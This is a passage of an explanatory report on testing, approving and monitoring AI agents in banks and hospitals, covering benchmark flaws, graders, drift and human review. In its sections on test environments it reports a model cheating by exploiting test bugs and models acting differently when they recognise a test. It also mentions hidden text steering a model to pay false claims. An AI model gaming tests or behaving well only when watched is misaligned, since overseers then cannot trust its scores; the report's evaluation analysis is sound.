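| No peer-reviewed evaluation | 20 |
| Early evaluation, such as a simulation, a benchmark or an observational study | 9 |
| Prospective study of the effect on clinical work | 0 |
| Randomised or similar trial of outcomes that matter to patients | 0 |

In a prospective study, researchers choose what to measure before following patients or staff over time. Without such a study, a hospital can know that an agent books appointments quickly but not whether urgent patients wait longer.

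Not all nine agents in the second row have strong evidence either. For two of them, a note-writing agent from Oracle and a Salesforce agent that makes follow-up calls, the map cites observational claims from vendors or the press. The list is also broad enough to include a general medical model and an education simulator, neither of which a hospital would use to run a clinic. Any trial published after October 2025 would be missing.

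Some of the 20 agents without a peer-reviewed evaluation do work much like the referral agent's. One schedules appointments by phone, and another triages patients' calls. A third, from Cohere Health, handles requests for insurers to approve treatment in advance. The vendor reports more than 12 million requests a year and says the agent automatically approves 90% of them. The agent appears to be heavily used, but a hospital would also need to know how many of its decisions were wrong.

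In *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found little research on agents in the strict sense. Of the 58 sources in their review, only 12 were about systems with abilities such as using tools or carrying out several steps. The rest covered related tools, policy and law. They searched for work on ethics and governance, so this isn't a count of clinical trials, and they stopped searching in June 2025.

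A hospital could run a prospective study of the referral agent by randomly assigning referrals to the agent or to staff and comparing how long urgent patients waited. A nurse would check the agent's decisions. If 25 of the hospital's 500 weekly referrals are urgent, the study would need about 24 weeks to include 300 urgent patients in each group, which is slow but much quicker than learning about delays from complaints.

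Public evidence from banks is mostly about how much they use agents, not how often the agents are wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20,000 employees at BNY, a large US bank, are building agents. At DBS, a Singapore bank, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. The payments company Stripe accepts more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after human review. The DBS and Stripe agents produce work for people to use or review, so even if their error rates were low, a bank could infer little about an agent that sends refunds itself.

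### A standard profile for each agent

Banks also lack a common way to describe what they have tested. Hsu and colleagues propose a "reliability profile" for each agent, based on the claim that the agent works reliably within stated limits. Hsu used to run the OCC as acting comptroller and now works with MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. A profile for the refund agent might look like this, with invented entries:

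| Part of the profile | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Handles whole disputes and asks staff for help in listed cases |
| Where it works | Card disputes from the bank's own customers |
| Permitted actions | Read records, refund up to $500, hand over to staff |
| Prohibited actions | Change customer details, refund a payment twice |
| Controls | Software that blocks refunds above $500 |
| Evidence | Test results for this exact version |
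| Minimum standard | No double refunds in 300 forced timeouts |
| Validity | Until a set date, or until a major change |

The profile describes the agent as the bank has set it up, so one vendor product could have several profiles with different permissions.

The proposal has three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the bank assembles its existing evidence. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own systems, and at Level 3, a qualified outside assessor runs the same tests. A separate benchmark would let banks compare their agents under the same conditions.

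Risk committees, boards, vendors and bank examiners could use the profiles. For example, an examiner could ask for the profile of every agent that moves money without prior approval and compare the limits different banks set. This would be especially helpful in the US, where SR 26-2 does not cover agents.

Large banks may need an extra profile for the platforms on which employees build agents. If 20,000 people can create or change agents, the bank can't review every agent from scratch. The platform's profile would set a limit for all agents built on it, such as "no agent built here can send money outside the bank". If even one agent broke that limit, the claim would be false, and the profiles of all agents relying on it would become void.

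A profile wouldn't cover fairness, explainability, legal compliance or whether cybersecurity is adequate, all of which are part of a risk review. The refund agent could therefore have a good profile and still treat customers more harshly if they write poor English.

Hsu and colleagues circulated the idea in September 2026 as a working draft for comment, with a plan to introduce profiles in stages. Profiles could give banks and examiners a shared vocabulary fairly soon, but the draft doesn't yet show that banks with profiles have fewer failures.

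### Will better models solve the problem?

One view is that agents will become more reliable as models become more capable, and there is some mathematical support for this. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The recent gains on *τ-Knowledge* suggest that accuracy could rise quickly.

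Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect. They also expect researchers to keep writing harder tests as models improve, so that accuracy on the latest tests stays well below 100%. This second argument is less persuasive for a bank, because card disputes don't get harder when the tests do. An agent could become very accurate at this one job while still failing on the latest tests.

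The other view is that an average success rate obscures the failures that matter most. Higher accuracy only partly addresses this objection. Even if the refund agent gets 99% of disputes right, the other 1% could be needless handovers, which take a few minutes each, or payments to fraudsters.

If the referral agent marked every referral as routine, it would classify 95% of them correctly and have a perfect consistency score. But it would miss all 1,300 urgent referrals in a year.

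Both views are partly right. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes overall, and banks and hospitals should retest agents they rejected a year ago. But accuracy and consistency scores don't show which mistakes remain, so institutions have to count the worst ones separately. Hsu and colleagues propose denying a profile to any agent that fails a minimum safety standard, however good its average. The right minimum also depends on who acts on the output. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

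## Why can a test environment give the wrong answer?

Most published scores for agents come from artificial test environments. A typical environment consists of a copy of the software the agent will use, a set of invented or anonymised records, a simulated user, and a grader that decides whether each run succeeded. If any of these differs from real work in a way that matters, the score can be too high or too low. More test runs make the score more precise but don't correct this error.

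Suppose the referral agent's vendor builds a test environment with 300 typed referrals, none with a page missing, and a calendar that never fails. A language model plays the patients and politely accepts the first appointment offered. The agent handles 294 referrals correctly, or 98%. At the hospital, some faxes arrive without page nine, the calendar goes down for maintenance, and an impatient caller may hang up while the agent is searching for a slot. The test included none of these cases, so even if the 98% is accurate, it doesn't measure how well the agent would handle them.

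### Copied systems and invented records

When an agent places an order in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on patient records, the benchmark checks only that the message has a valid format and then reports success, without sending the order to the record system. A buyer could easily miss this. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) describes 1,000 runs in which agents issued 189 orders, none of which reached the records. The grader scores the transcript of the run, although *ClinEnv* describes it as scoring the state of the records afterwards.

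The benchmark's developers acknowledge this, and it probably matters little when the task is a single potassium order. It would matter more for the referral agent, which has to keep track of its own bookings. If the copied calendar didn't store them, the agent might offer one slot to two patients, or fail to find a booking it had made and book again. The test would then count errors that might never happen at the hospital.

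Copied systems can also have fewer faults than the real ones. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) adds tool faults to MedAgentBench's tasks to see how agents recover. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) imitates a hospital record system, two portals for dealing with insurers, and an electronic fax service. A hospital could build something similar and add faults, such as a fax that stops halfway or a calendar that shows yesterday's bookings.

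Invented records can leave out the entries that agents misread. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) points out that an order for a drug doesn't prove that the patient received it, and that a result marked as entered in error isn't a negative result. Its tests repeat the same question with different versions of a patient's chart. A hospital could similarly write three versions of a referral letter, one with a worrying laboratory result, one without it and one that marks it as an error.

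Real records would avoid some of these problems, but few researchers use them. Bielick and colleagues report that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in healthcare used real patient data, and only 0.2%, or about one, tested administrative tasks.

### Simulated users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much an agent's success rate changes when people play the customer instead of a language model. They ran the same agent on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with 451 people as customers. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%.

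The transcripts suggest this is because simulators write differently from people. Only 1% of messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, were short, compared with 29% of people's, and it was polite about three times as often. Simulators also tend to give details too early. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks, which removes the step the task was meant to test. If a simulated patient opens with her full name, date of birth and doctor, the hospital won't learn whether the referral agent can tell two patients with the same name apart.

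Testing with simulated customers can make an agent's score too low as well as too high. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 retail tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer, then had people in four countries try them with the agent. With US participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. A bank therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

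Results also differed between groups of customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. A simulator that always writes in the same style would hide this gap, which would matter to a bank's consumer-protection staff.

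People in both studies were playing a role, and someone with a worrying symptom may be much less patient than a paid participant. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Telling a simulator to behave more like a person may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with one model, some of its behaviour became more realistic but its overall realism score fell.

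### Checks that pass bad work and fail good work

In one *PhysicianBench* run, the agent's written plan called for an urgent cardiology referral, but the agent never created the referral. A grader that read only the plan would have missed the omission. Several teams have audited benchmarks for such gaps.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the graders of six benchmarks, mostly by giving them work known to be right or wrong. OpenAI examined two coding benchmarks in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

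| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with faults | Audit by |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 57 (39%) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Agents' Last Exam, mixed professional tasks | 82 | 27 (33%) | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSWE, coding | 106 | 36 (34%) | Zhang and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 138 that a model often failed | At least 59.4% | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Pro, coding | 731 | About 30% | OpenAI |

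The 59.4% applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tests are one reason a model fails. The 138 make up 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If 82 of them are faulty, at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty, and the full share depends on the problems OpenAI didn't audit.

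Most of these tests were too strict. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, they required a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task didn't specify. A test of the referral agent would have the first flaw if it accepted only the 9 a.m. appointment when 10 a.m. was just as good.

Other checks are too lenient. On 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, the right response is to change nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database check. The grader checks nothing else on 23 of those tasks. The hospital could make the same mistake with referrals that the agent should hand over to the nurse. An agent that crashed would pass unless the test confirmed that the nurse received the case. The audited banking tasks use the same policy documents as *τ-Knowledge*,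 so weak checks may have raised some of the scores on that benchmark too.

The share of faulty tasks doesn't show how wrong the scores are. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found a tax test whose grader deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Correcting this raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, with no change to the answers themselves. By contrast, repairing a science benchmark changed the scores listed in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) by no more than two points in either direction.

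Some faults involve the kind of rule the referral agent would have to follow. Xiao and Cai describe a scheduling task that allowed at most one hour between requests, while its grader allowed 24 hours. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a task that asked for a meeting to be moved two hours later, so that it would have ended after the 6 p.m. limit. The grader marked a model wrong for correctly refusing.

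Switching to a newer benchmark may not help. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after its second audit found 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks to be flawed. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because OpenAI's also includes tasks with tests that are too lenient.

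### When the grader is a language model

A fixed grading program usually makes the same mistake every time, but a language model used as a grader may not. MCP-Atlas, one of the six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues audited, uses a single language model to grade all 500 tasks. When they gave the model identical input twice, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected 47 correct answers that merely reworded the reference answer.

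A hospital could validate such a grader by having triage nurses judge a sample of runs and comparing the verdicts. Simple agreement can be misleading if failures are rare. Suppose the nurses find 50 failures in 1,000 runs. A grader that passes every run agrees with them 95% of the time without catching a single failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

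A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, out of 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Good runs wrongly failed, out of 950 | 0 | 30 |
| Agreement with the nurses | 95% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.65 |

Grader B passes 93% of runs and the nurses pass 95%, so they would agree by chance on 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.05, or 88.7%, of runs. Kappa shows that B is much better than A, although their agreement rates differ only slightly. It doesn't show which failures B missed, so the hospital should review those ten separately in case they include urgent patients.

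The experts may also disagree with each other. Ahmadi Achachlouei plans a trial of agents in bank validation that would fail if the two validators' kappa, a measure of their agreement, fell below 0.60 on any type of judgement for which it could be calculated. If two experienced nurses can't agree on what counts as urgent, the hospital should clarify its criteria before it concludes that the grader is wrong.

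Language-model graders also have biases. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with those of the people who had just used the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than they did and overestimated how willing they would be to use it again, but was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. A grader that compares two answers may also favour one because of the order in which they appear. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a comparison as correct only if the grader picks the right answer in both orders.

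The customer's judgment isn't always a good reference either. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures. Some of those checks were probably too strict, but a customer will also be satisfied with a refund that the bank's policy forbids. An experienced member of the disputes team is a better reference for judging the refund agent.

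Another way to validate a grader is to plant errors and check whether the grader flags them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) does this with clinical orders, using MedAgentBench's tasks and 15 extra tasks about replacing potassium or magnesium. Planting errors takes less of the experts' time, because the testers already know which orders they changed. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

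Even careful testers can miss faults in their own software. Ahmadi Achachlouei lists nine faults in earlier versions of the test for bank validation, although each version had passed all of its own checks. One version passed all 41 checks with five faults in it. Because of one of these faults, the program that was supposed to compare two scorecards never ran the second one, so every comparison passed.

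### One model, three estimates

The result can depend on the scoring rules even when everyone agrees on what the agent did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tests include more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

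In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
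| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval in the middle row.

The same choice affects simpler scores, such as a success rate. Suppose the refund agent handles 60 of 100 disputes properly, reaches the right decision on 15 by breaking a rule, and gets 25 wrong. Its success rate is 60% if the bank counts the 15 as failures, 71% if it leaves them out, and 75% if it counts them as successes. A risk review should use 60%, because all 15 broke the specification. The bank should still report the 15 separately, since breaking a rule may need a different fix than a wrong decision.

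### Realistic tests can do harm

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so an agent that follows the rules in a test may not follow them in live work. The referral agent could easily recognise a test environment if every patient is called "Test Patient" and every phone number ends in 0000. More realistic records make this less likely, but a reviewer can't be sure that the agent hasn't recognised the test.

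Realistic tests can also cause real damage. In 2026, misconfigured tests let agents reach the systems of real organisations. A more ordinary mistake at a hospital could still hurt someone. If the test version of the referral agent had a working phone line, it could tell a real patient that her appointment had moved. If it used the live calendar, it could fill slots that patients needed.

| Test of the referral agent | What the hospital could learn | What could go wrong |
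|---|---|---|
| Invented referrals in an isolated copy | Whether the agent follows its rules in simple cases | The hospital trusts a score that is too high |
| Anonymised past referrals in an isolated copy | How it copes with real letters and poor faxes | Someone identifies a patient from the details |
| Live referrals, with bookings and messages blocked | Whether it flags today's urgent cases | A faulty block lets a message through |
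| Live referrals, with real bookings | How patients and clinics respond | An urgent patient waits too long |

Each test is more informative than the one above it but exposes patients to more risk. The hospital can reduce that risk by causing outages and missing pages only in the isolated copy, where nobody depends on the calendar. It can then reserve the live test for what a copy can't show, such as whether patients answer the agent's messages. Before any test, someone other than the vendor should check which phone numbers, accounts and networks the agent can reach.

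This doesn't fully resolve the reviewer's dilemma, because some of the cases where live evidence would be most useful, such as an urgent referral on a barely legible fax, are also those where a mistake could do the most harm.

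## How long does an approval stay valid?

An approval covers the version of the agent that reviewers tested, under the conditions in which they tested it. A bank can use the same credit-scoring model for years, but an agent that runs on another company's language model can change overnight without the bank doing anything. Reviewers use the term "drift" for a change in a tool's behaviour or performance after approval. No fixed period suits every agent, so an approval should last until there is a change that could make the tests out of date.

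### What can change, and who would notice

| What changes | Example for the refund agent | Would anyone tell the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The vendor switches to a new version | Perhaps, depending on the contract |
| Instructions | Someone adds "be generous to loyal customers" | Yes for the bank's own edits if staff follow procedure; perhaps not for the vendor's |
| Tools | The payment system reports timeouts differently | Usually, but the message may not reach the agent's owner |
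| Connected data | The merchant database stops updating on Sundays | Often not |
| Permissions | A manager raises the refund limit to $1,000 | Yes, because the bank makes the change |
| Other agents | An agent that summarises merchants' replies starts leaving out delivery dates | Only if the bank records which agents depend on each other |
| Customers | Fraudsters learn which wording works | No |

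A hospital faces the same changes, and its patients change too. If a new group of doctors starts sending patients with more complicated conditions, the referral agent's old test results become less relevant, even though nobody has changed the software.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a map of which agents depend on each other's output. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure automatically blocked the six that relied on it, directly or indirectly, while the other ten kept running.

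The vendor can also force a change by retiring the model. The bank will probably get advance notice, since the agent would otherwise stop working without warning, but it can't refuse the change. Before the retirement date, it has to test a replacement and rewrite any instructions that the new model responds to differently. If the replacement fails the tests, the bank has no approved version left, and staff have to go back to handling the disputes themselves.

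### Review by date or review after a change

Suppose the bank approves the refund agent in January, when it succeeds on 97% of disputes, and an update in March cuts that to 94%. With 2,000 disputes a week, the agent makes 60 more weekly mistakes. A bank that relied on an annual review would discover the drop the following January, after about 2,600 extra mistakes. A review triggered by the update could find the problem before the new version reached customers.

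That works only if someone notices the update. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest software that records each agent's model version and a digital fingerprint of its instructions, and regularly checks the provider's system for a new version. A change would alter the agent's status in the inventory, and an agent without validated status couldn't run. This guards well against unnoticed updates, but even a harmless update could stop the bank's dispute handling for a day.

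The bank could also test the agent every night. In 2024, Innolitics, a consultancy for medical device makers, asked the FDA whether nightly tests would be enough to catch a cloud vendor changing a model unexpectedly (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). Testing the agent on fifty new disputes a night would soon reveal a large drop in performance. But reliably detecting a fall from 97% to 94% would take 750 runs, or about 15 nights.

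An agent's reasoning can also drift while its results look stable. For each top-tier agent, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose comparing its recorded reasoning with that from at least 500 earlier runs. The threshold for a warning is hard to set. In their simulation, one common method raised warnings for about 90% of the top-tier agents whose behaviour hadn't changed. They avoided this by calibrating the threshold on samples of the same size as those it would check in use.

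The bank needs scheduled reviews as well as reviews after known changes, because its customers can change without notice. The OCC also recognises that validating an agent once may not be enough.

### Can a bank reproduce what its agent did?

An update can also make past decisions harder to explain. If an examiner asks why an agent refused a loan six months ago, the bank may want to run the case again. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports four studies that tested whether this works.

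In the first, Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which came out over 185 days. Each release handled every case three times, and Han compared its most common decision on each case with the first release's. The second release matched on all 32 cases, but the number of matches later fell to 29. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as holding an investment instead of buying more. The third and fourth releases changed decisions on different cases, so a bank couldn't use the overall match rate to identify which past decisions to recheck.

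Keeping the same model version helps, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and the newest Claude model in the study rejected requests to set it. An older Claude model, fixed to a dated release with the temperature at zero, still gave a different decision in one of 320 runs. A small model on a local machine had no such deviations in 320 runs. Han treats the single deviation as proof that decisions can change, not as an estimate of how often they do.

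The second study varied the number of agents working on each case. With the model fixed and the temperature at zero, a single agent made the same decisions every time it was rerun, and so did a chain of ten. But the two arrangements agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A bank should therefore retest a system when it adds or rearranges agents, even if the model stays the same.

The third study used an ordinary credit model, with no language model or randomness. Han refitted it on more data and compared the two versions on 1,937 real applications. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.7901 and 0.7899, but 23 decisions changed. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 55.8% to 54.9%, just below the 55% threshold for refusal, so the new version referred the case to staff. A bank that kept the old version could reproduce the original refusal and check the reasons for it. Banks can easily keep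 old versions of their own credit models, but they usually can't keep a copy of a vendor's language model.

In the fourth study, which used 32 real credit applications, a small model produced exactly the same record every time. It did so by approving everyone, including 12 applicants the earlier credit model had refused. Perfect reproducibility, like a perfect consistency score, doesn't mean the decisions were good.

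Han concludes that banks should reauthorise an agent whenever its model, the arrangement of agents or the available controls change. They should also keep a complete record of each decision, including:

- the model itself, if the bank runs its own copy
- the exact responses from each tool
- the temperature and other settings
- the messages between agents
- the policy thresholds in force at the time

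If the vendor won't provide what the bank needs to repeat a decision, Han recommends giving the agent less authority or running a model locally.

The case for reauthorisation is convincing, though the 2011 guidance already told banks to validate a model again after a material change. The problem is harder now because another company makes the change. The evidence is also limited, because Han used small sets of cases, ran most of the multi-agent tests on small models, and didn't show that any vendor had secretly altered a fixed version.

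For the refund agent, a good log may matter more than being able to repeat a decision. Nobody can rerun an employee's decision either. The bank mainly needs to show that the agent opened the shop's reply, what the reply contained and which rule the agent applied. It can keep those records without the vendor's help. They won't prove that the agent refused for the reason it wrote down, but a person could use them to check whether the refusal was right.

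### What retesting costs

To test whether an update has reduced success from 97% to 94%, the bank can compare runs of the old and new versions. It wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size (the power). The number of runs of each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.94 × 0.06) / (0.97 − 0.94)² ≈ 750

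The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Smaller falls take many more runs to detect:

| Fall in success rate | Extra failures per 2,000 disputes | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 97% to 90% | 140 | 190 |
| 97% to 94% | 60 | 750 |
| 97% to 96% | 20 | 5,300 |

For one agent, 750 runs is manageable. But a bank that updates each of its 50 agents six times a year would have 300 updates to test. Even if it could reuse the old versions' results, it would need 225,000 new runs a year. Checking the logs at five minutes each would take 18,750 hours, or about a year's work for ten full-time employees.

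Even after all that work, the bank would miss one in five real falls to 94%. If none of the 300 updates had any effect, seven or eight would still appear to cause a significant fall. The bank would also have to repeat its separate tests for double refunds and stolen identities.

The bank needs fewer runs if it tests both versions on the same disputes. If the new version does worse on 4% of them and better on 1%, about 430 disputes are enough to detect the difference. Programs can check the simpler requirements, and the bank can test low-risk agents less. Narayanan and Nagaraj, for example, require only checks on the distribution of outputs for Tier 3 agents. If the vendor allows it, the bank could also take updates four times a year instead of at every release.

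Banks could share some of this work. Han found that two systems evaluated 78% to 90% of automated mortgage decisions each year from 2019 to 2023 in the six US states with the most applications. Those systems aren't agents, but if banks rely on language models from a few vendors in the same way, many will have to test the same update at once.

### Approving changes in advance

Device makers can ask the FDA to approve certain changes before they make them. They do this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan has three parts:

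1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change.
2. **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The maker can release a change without a new application if the change is in the plan and passes its tests. Otherwise, the maker will probably need to apply again. The plans are optional, and the FDA recommends limiting them to a few specific changes that the maker can test.

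In one of the FDA's examples, software highlights possible cancers on medical images. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software to work faster, provided that its sensitivity and specificity stay above set limits. Under the plan, the maker can release a version that is 20% faster and equally accurate, but not one for use with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't mention that change. The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, supports such plans but hasn't yet formalised them in its device regulations, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*.

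A hospital could write a similar plan for the referral agent even if the FDA doesn't regulate it:

| Planned change | Test | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the language model | Flags all of 300 urgent referrals and makes no double bookings in 300 forced calendar failures | Keep the old version |
| New referral form from a group of doctors | Matches 100 sample forms to the right patients | Staff read those forms |
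| One more outpatient clinic | Applies that clinic's urgency criteria correctly in 300 urgent cases | Leave the clinic out |

Letting the agent cancel other patients' appointments would fall outside the plan and need a full review. The hospital should also use new referrals for each test, because otherwise staff may gradually adjust the agent's instructions to suit the test cases.

### When the model belongs to someone else

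The first row of that table is the hardest to justify. A device maker that retrains its own software knows what it changed, but a hospital may know only that the vendor has released a new version. The FDA wants a plan to describe specific changes, and "the vendor updates the model" is hardly specific.

The hospital can still agree on the tests in advance and accept any version that passes them, so the committee wouldn't have to meet for every update. But a new model could fail in ways the old one never did, and the tests may not cover those failures. The approach is therefore better suited to an agent whose mistakes staff can reverse than to one that decides which patients are urgent.

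The FDA raised the same problem in a discussion paper in August 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency wants makers to evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it, and asks how contracts and technical controls could help them detect and respond to a vendor's updates. The options for handling changes range from internal documentation to FDA authorisation before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

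The FDA also suggests that model vendors could voluntarily give it confidential information, which device makers could then cite in their applications. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that device makers often can't see this information, so the arrangement might help them. Innolitics says the vendors' files could include commitments to give notice of updates, but the FDA acknowledges that vendors have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026, and Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years.

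### What the contract can settle

Until then, an institution's control over updates depends mainly on its contracts. It would want three terms in particular:

- **Notice of changes.** The vendor says in advance when it will change the model, the agent's instructions or its tools.
- **Fixed versions.** The agent stays on a dated version until the institution has tested the next one.
- **Rollback.** The institution can return to the previous version if the new one causes trouble.

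Older contracts may include none of these. In PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*, the law firm Polsinelli warns that an existing vendor can switch models or introduce agents under a contract that predates them. The firm recommends terms covering notice of material changes, audit rights and liability for errors that harm customers. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes now.

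Vendors have understandable reasons to resist giving advance notice of changes or keeping old versions available. If someone discovers hidden text that makes a model pay false claims, the vendor will want to fix it for every customer that day. Waiting sixty days would leave the bank exposed, and returning to an earlier version could bring the flaw back. Old versions also cost money, because the vendor has to keep computers and staff available for a shrinking number of customers. And a vendor can't easily promise identical behaviour, since even an unchanged version can give different answers to the same question.

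A reasonable compromise would let the vendor make urgent security fixes at once, provided it tells the bank immediately and the bank can suspend the agent while it runs a short test. For other updates, the vendor would keep the old and new versions available for a set period, which has to be long enough for the bank to finish its review. If testing takes four weeks and the committee meets once a month, 30 days isn't enough.

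The company that sells the agent may not be able to agree to this, because it often rents the language model from another company. The seller can't promise a hospital six months of access to a version that its supplier will retire in three. A bank or hospital that runs an openly available model on its own computers can keep using the same version, but it has to fix security flaws itself and may have to accept a less capable model.

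## Can human approval and narrow permissions make up for missing tests?

Human approval and narrow permissions can make up for some missing tests. If a bank caps what an agent can pay out and can recover most wrong payments, it knows roughly how much it could lose, even if it doesn't know how often the agent fails. Human approval is a weaker substitute than it looks, because reviewers miss many errors, and how many they miss depends on how many the agent makes. Both safeguards help less in a hospital, where a single action can cause irreversible harm.

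### How many errors a reviewer catches

Suppose a large bank uses the refund agent for 1,000 disputes a day, and an employee has to approve each decision before it takes effect. The table shows how many wrong decisions would still get through each day.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | If 2% of decisions are wrong | If 6% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12 |
| 50% | 10 | 30 |
| 30% | 14 | 42 |

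If the agent gets 2% of decisions wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 0.4% of all decisions wrong, and one who catches half leaves 1% wrong. The last column shows why approval can't simply replace testing. If the agent's real error rate is three times the bank's estimate, three times as many errors reach customers than the bank expected, whatever share the reviewer catches.

The 30% row is realistic. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it. For each error, 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with it properly, epocrates reports, so only 25% to 35% handled it properly.

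Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. Training doesn't remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

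Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Human reviewers can still catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, a wrong word in a transcript may be easier to notice than a plausible but wrong decision. Omissions are especially hard to spot, according to the same review, and the referral agent's worst error, a missing urgent flag, is an omission.

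### When the evidence looks good

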